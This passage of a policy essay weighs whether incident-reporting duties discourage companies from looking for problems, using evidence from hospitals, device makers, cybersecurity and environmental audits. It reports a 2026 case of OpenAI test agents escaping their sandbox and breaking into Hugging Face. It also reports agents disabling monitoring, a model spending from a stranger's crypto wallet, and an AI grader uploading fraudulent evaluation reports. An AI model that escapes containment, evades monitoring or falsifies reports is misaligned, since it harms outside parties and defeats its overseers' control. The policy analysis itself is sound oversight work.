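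Hospitals did not always report the events they found. Federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those 94 events to an outside body, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that they reported five. Two of the events they failed to report to states had contributed to deaths. HHS OIG attributes some of this to confusion about the rules. One hospital, for example, wrongly believed that a patient's infection had developed before admission. Even obvious harm can go unreported. A study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and put a resident in hospital.

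Hospitals also show that a monitoring duty may achieve little if nobody enforces it. Medicare requires hospitals to track errors and analyse their causes, much as the EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems. Yet hospitals' reporting systems missed 86% of harm in the first study. Hospital accreditors told HHS OIG that they did not examine how a hospital collects reports unless they saw evidence of a problem. In 2025, HHS OIG recommended that Medicare's inspectors prioritise this duty. Its tracker now lists the recommendation as closed and unimplemented.

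The best evidence that looking for problems can hurt those who do it comes from research on *surveillance bias*, in which those who look harder find more and therefore appear worse. Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure*, studied blood clots after surgery in 954,926 patient discharges from 2,786 hospitals. They divided the hospitals into four groups by how often they scanned patients for clots. The group that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and had 5.0 clots per 1,000. The group that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 and had 13.5 clots, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

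Hospitals with more accreditations and other signs of quality gave preventive treatment more reliably, but their measured clot rates were higher, at 6.4 per 1,000 in the top group against 4.8 in the bottom one. A patient choosing a hospital by its clot rate could easily have picked one that did not check for clots. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of research on brain-injury patients, shows the same effect. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they tested on suspicion, and in 20.7% in the one study where they scanned everyone twice a week.

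A careful AI developer might fear something similar. If regulators or journalists rank companies by the number of incidents they report, the company with the best monitoring may look the most dangerous. But Bilimoria and colleagues show only that hospitals had a reason to scan less, not that any did. That reason came from public comparison of rates, which a confidential report to a state agency would not produce.

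Makers of medical devices resemble AI developers more than hospitals do, because they sell a product and learn of many failures from customers. They must tell the US Food and Drug Administration within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the agency received between September 2019 and December 2022. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, manufacturers sent 71% of the reports on time and took more than six months from learning of the event to send another 9%. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

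Most device makers told the regulator promptly, but a few did not, and Everhart and colleagues could not determine why. Their method relies on the date each company said it learned of the event, so it cannot detect a company that delayed finding out.

Both HHS OIG studies depended on the detailed notes that hospitals keep on every patient. Hospitals need these notes for treatment, so they keep them whether or not they ever investigate an error, and an outside physician can read them years later. AI companies may lack an equivalent record. A developer's logs could serve the same purpose, but only if the company keeps them long enough and lets an outsider search them.

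### Cybersecurity

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The 72 hours start when a company reasonably believes an attack has occurred, the same standard New York and Illinois chose for AI.

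CIRCIA gives companies much more legal protection than the state AI laws do. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report. Litigants cannot obtain the report, or drafts and messages that the company wrote solely to prepare it, although they can still seek the underlying logs. Government agencies generally may not penalise a company using information they obtained only from its report. A company that fails to report loses much of this protection, because CISA can subpoena the information and pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators.

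None of this has yet affected anyone's behaviour, because the duty begins only once CISA issues a final rule. The agency missed its legal deadline of October 2025, and EDUCAUSE doubted in *CISA Announces Town Hall Meetings on CIRCIA Regulations* that it would meet its next target, May 2026. CISA then aimed for September. The rule was still not out on 4 September, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026).

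Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that attackers are already using. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report later, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. They file through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention rules for delaying the circulation of a notification, which matters because details of an unrepaired weakness would help other attackers.

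Like most of the AI duties, the Act lets a manufacturer fix a flaw that it finds in its own tests without reporting it. Checking whether attackers have already used the flaw is riskier, because if they have, the manufacturer must report it within 24 hours. The Act's wider obligations, including regular security testing, apply only from December 2027.

Older American data breach laws provide some evidence of what mandatory reporting achieves. Wei and Heim describe a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that state laws requiring companies to report breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thief had taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches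 fell by 13.1%.

This is the most encouraging result in the three fields because the study measures harm to the public, not the number of reports. If the duty had done great damage by leading companies to stop looking for breaches, complaints should have risen. But the study does not measure detection effort directly, and a company might protect its data better while investigating breaches less.

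A study of breach investigations suggests that companies may also limit what they learn about their own problems because they fear lawsuits. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than sixty people who deal with breaches, including lawyers and forensic investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). Companies often have a lawyer hire the investigators, hoping that attorney-client privilege will keep the findings out of court. To protect that privilege, lawyers told investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, restricted who at the company could read the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report at all.

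Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods blame this on litigation, not the duty to report, because the lawyers feared that customers suing over the breach would obtain the investigation report. The investigators still looked for the cause, so the study is mainly evidence about what companies write down. But engineers who never see the findings may leave the same weakness in place, and Wei and Heim note that companies with thin records also have less to put in a compulsory report. The kind of privilege also matters, because attorney-client privilege encourages a company to treat an investigation as legal work, while the 2005 hospital law encourages hospitals to send a written analysis to safety experts.

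Cybersecurity is an imperfect guide to AI because the company that reports a breach is usually a victim of it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that security reporting assumes an attacker who harms the system's operator, while AI safety aims to protect outsiders from the system itself. A company whose files were stolen wants to know how the thief got in, but a developer may prefer not to know that its model helped the thief.

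## Have AI companies looked less, and which rules would keep them looking?

Nobody appears to have measured whether developers in California have looked for problems less since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A study would need to compare their testing and monitoring before and after that date, but companies do not publish those figures. The statute (text on Counsel Stack) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to report on incidents to the legislature and the governor, but a low incident count could mean either that models behaved well or that nobody checked.

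The public record has the same weakness. Lemieux and Abouzeid (*Deviant Machines*, 2026) studied 18 incidents in which AI agents broke rules set by developers or others. They caution that they could study only disclosed cases, so a company that had stopped looking would be missing from their data. The Future Society's report on a conference in Athens (2026) treats late detection and the difficulty of encouraging disclosure as separate problems, and OpenAI had both in 2026.

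### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of it from Hugging Face, days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal security alert on 19 July started an investigation, which connected the company's agents to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face and made the incident public on 21 July. But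 Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July, so in both accounts it noticed before OpenAI did.

OpenAI had missed an earlier chance. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, neither of which should have been possible. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not understand the significance of what that team had seen. Staff rebuilt the affected system and testing resumed. Economic models treat a firm as a single decision-maker that chooses whether to look, but at OpenAI some people had looked and their findings did not reach the people who needed them.

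Fear of a reporting duty does not explain this failure well, because SB 53 required so little. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Only the category for deceptive models could have applied, since the others require death, injury or catastrophic damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. But the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was hard to argue that it showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI could have complied by submitting little more than a date and a short summary.

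OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has its limits and that an expanded law would last longer.

OpenAI then searched harder. It reviewed old records of what its agents had done and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company published six more incidents and introduced an internal process for reporting safety issues. By mid-October its disclosures page listed 19 incidents. Most dated from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), but OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. On 26 June, for example,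 a model paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, and OpenAI found out in September.

This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that developers prefer not to know, because OpenAI was searching after a public scandal and had little reason to think that SB 53 would make it report what it found. We can't infer from its behaviour how hard a company would look if every discovery started a 15-day reporting deadline.

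In September, outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

### What the lawsuit punishes

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it constantly oversaw its tests. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

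He also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. According to the complaint, it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He called the company's response to the attack extensive and transparent (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

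A lawyer advising another developer could draw opposite lessons from this. One is to look less, because Bonta uses OpenAI's own publications against it, including its October report that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring, and a developer can't publish what it never discovered. The other is to keep looking, because Bonta's central charge is poor monitoring. A company that looks less exposes itself to the same charge and may have to learn of its next incident from a victim.

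The money at stake is uncertain. California seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two together would owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices.

The gap between 80 incidents and 27 reflects how much OpenAI told outsiders, since it had already found the other incidents. The case is therefore much stronger support for the fear that companies will disclose fewer problems than for the fear that they will stop looking as hard for them. It also suggests that weak monitoring can have ordinary causes, such as haste and poor communication, that lawmakers would not fix by making reports safer to file.

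### What environmental audits show about safe harbors and privilege

Safe harbors and evidentiary privileges both reduce what a firm stands to lose by finding a problem. In the worked example above, halving the cost of reporting was enough to make testing worthwhile again.

Many American factories audit themselves for breaches of pollution rules, and in the 1990s their owners complained that regulators and plaintiffs could use the results against them. Starting with Oregon in 1993, a number of states made such audits privileged, gave companies immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, or did both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws and offered narrower protections in its 1995 Audit Policy.

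The EPA's Audit Policy, revised in 2000, waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic auditing, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly. Without systematic auditing, the company can still get 75% off that part. The EPA may take back whatever the company saved by breaking the law. It offers no discount for repeated violations, serious harm, or violations found through monitoring the company already had to do.

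Researchers disagree about how well these protections worked. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed industrial facilities in 1998 and found no sign that audit laws had led more of them to audit. Such surveys depend on what companies say about themselves, and many large companies already audited for their own reasons.

The EPA cited the number of disclosures under its policy as proof that the policy worked. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) checked that claim by comparing the violations companies disclosed with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often involved failures to file paperwork than illegal emissions. Companies may have searched mainly for cheap problems, or they may have found expensive ones and fixed them quietly. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because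 they include only what companies chose to disclose.

The academics Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in *Coerced Confessions* (2008) that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action. Immunity for disclosed violations also made disclosure more likely. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and polluted less. Regulators had also shifted inspections away from these facilities, and their later records suggest that they deserved the leniency.

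For *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), the economists Santiago Guerrero and Robert Innes compared pollution from industrial facilities in states with different audit laws from 1989 to 2003. Privilege tended to reduce both toxic pollution and government inspections, which the economists attribute to more auditing. Broad immunity had the opposite effect, and they concluded that it weakened companies' reasons to prevent pollution.

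Their finding on privilege conflicts with the 1998 survey, although some audits may have become more thorough even if no more facilities conducted them. Their finding on immunity is compatible with Short and Toffel's, because a company that expects forgiveness may report more of its violations and also take less care. States did not adopt these laws at random, so some of the difference in pollution could have other causes. Even so, a study of pollution is more useful here than a count of self-reported violations.

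For AI, this evidence favours a narrow privilege over broad immunity. A privilege could cover a developer's written analysis of an incident while leaving the underlying logs available to courts, much as hospital law leaves the patient's medical record available. It would reduce the legal risk of writing down what went wrong, but a careless company might use the protected document to shield embarrassing facts. McGregor suggests a version that needs no new law, in which a company's own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to its liability. But engineers might receive the requirements without the explanation, as happened with some breach investigations.

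A safe harbor from the state AI laws' fines would change little, because those fines are small and a company can already avoid them by reporting on time. To matter, it would have to limit suits like Bonta's. If it did so under conditions like the EPA's, OpenAI would probably have received no leniency for the July attack, because the victim had already announced it and OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May. But OpenAI might have qualified for leniency on some of the June incidents that it later found by searching its own records.

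### Penalties for not looking

Under a monitoring duty, a firm can be penalized for not looking, as it is for skipping the test in the worked example. In August, OpenAI proposed such a duty for itself and its competitors. Although it had once opposed SB 53, it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It was the first major lab to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

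OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past an outsider's security controls and compromise that outsider's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits this definition, but several of OpenAI's other incidents probably do not, including the cryptocurrency purchase and a case on 6 October in which an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. The definition also excludes cases where a model deceives its developer without touching anyone else's systems. Outsiders are least likely to discover that kind of problem, so a monitoring duty would add the most there.

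*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a November 2026 announcement by the Governor of California, goes further. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature has yet to act on these recommendations.

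Minimum standards would deal with Arnold and Llerena's complaint about optional risk assessments, but deciding what counts as enough is difficult. If the standard lists particular tests, companies may run those and stop. A rule from early 2026 that focused on publicly released models would have missed the experimental model that drove the July attack.

Pfaff and Sanchirico considered a more flexible approach in an earlier article, *Environmental Self-Auditing* (2000). They showed that a company has the right incentives if its fine depends on how hard it investigated. Regulators often cannot observe that effort, so Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed three substitutes: how the company detected the violation, whether it disclosed it, and what it did to correct it. Under this approach, a company that catches an escape with its own monitoring would pay a smaller fine than one that hears about it from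 the victim.

A monitoring duty can also conflict with a safe harbor. The EPA does not reduce penalties for violations found through legally required monitoring, because the company had to look anyway. If California adopted both a broad monitoring duty and the EPA's conditions, most discoveries would fall outside the safe harbor. Lawmakers could avoid this by also reducing penalties for problems found through required monitoring, as long as the company reported them promptly and had not ignored earlier warnings.

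### Reports on a schedule

Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report many incidents periodically and give immediate notice only of the most severe. Engineers could then fix a problem before writing it up, and a single discovery would attract less attention. They would also let companies anonymise and combine reports, so that nobody is worse off for having looked for problems.

This reduces the burden of each finding and makes it harder for a company to stay silent. A company that must report every quarter has to say something, even if only that it found nothing, and a false statement is riskier than no statement.

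But aggregation can remove the details that make a report useful. Bonta's office knows that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times, and it is suing partly because it could not learn enough about what happened. Arnold and Llerena themselves want to know how OpenAI detected the breach, how long that took and whether anything similar had happened before. A total would not include these details. Delay is also risky if other companies have the same weakness and attackers could use it.

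Regulators could ask companies to report how much they searched as well as how many incidents they found. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Because the institute gave the number of runs, readers can tell whether a high count comes from frequent problems or from many checks. Patients comparing hospitals by clot rate could not tell these apart. Comparisons would still need care, since a company could lower its rate by running many easy tests.

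### Making ignorance harder to keep

The remaining remedies make it more likely that someone else will find what the company missed. This makes it riskier for the company not to look, without adding any burden to an honest search.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. Users see failures that a developer's tests never produce, and a regulator can compare their reports with the developer's account. Users will also send in many trivial or mistaken complaints. The larger limitation is that ordinary users don't use models that are still in testing, which is when OpenAI's agents caused most of their trouble.

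Newsom recently signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. An auditor could search a company's old logs, much as federal investigators searched hospital records, and compare what it finds with what the company reported. This would be the most direct check on whether a company looks for its own problems, but it depends on companies keeping the logs and on auditors not fearing that they will lose a client if they find too much.

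Whistleblowers can reveal only what someone inside the company has already noticed, so protecting them does more to stop companies from hiding problems than to help them find new ones. Protection would still have been valuable in late May, when one OpenAI team knew something that the rest of the company did not understand. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed which workers the law protects. But if protection were broader, managers who fear leaks might let fewer employees see test results, and information was already spreading poorly within OpenAI.

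Victims have the strongest reason to look for incidents, and Hugging Face had the staff to do it. The German wiki did not, and researchers found the agents' posts there only by reconstructing deleted pages from its edit history. A developer that relies on outsiders to find its incidents will hear mainly from those who can afford a security team, and only after the damage has begun.
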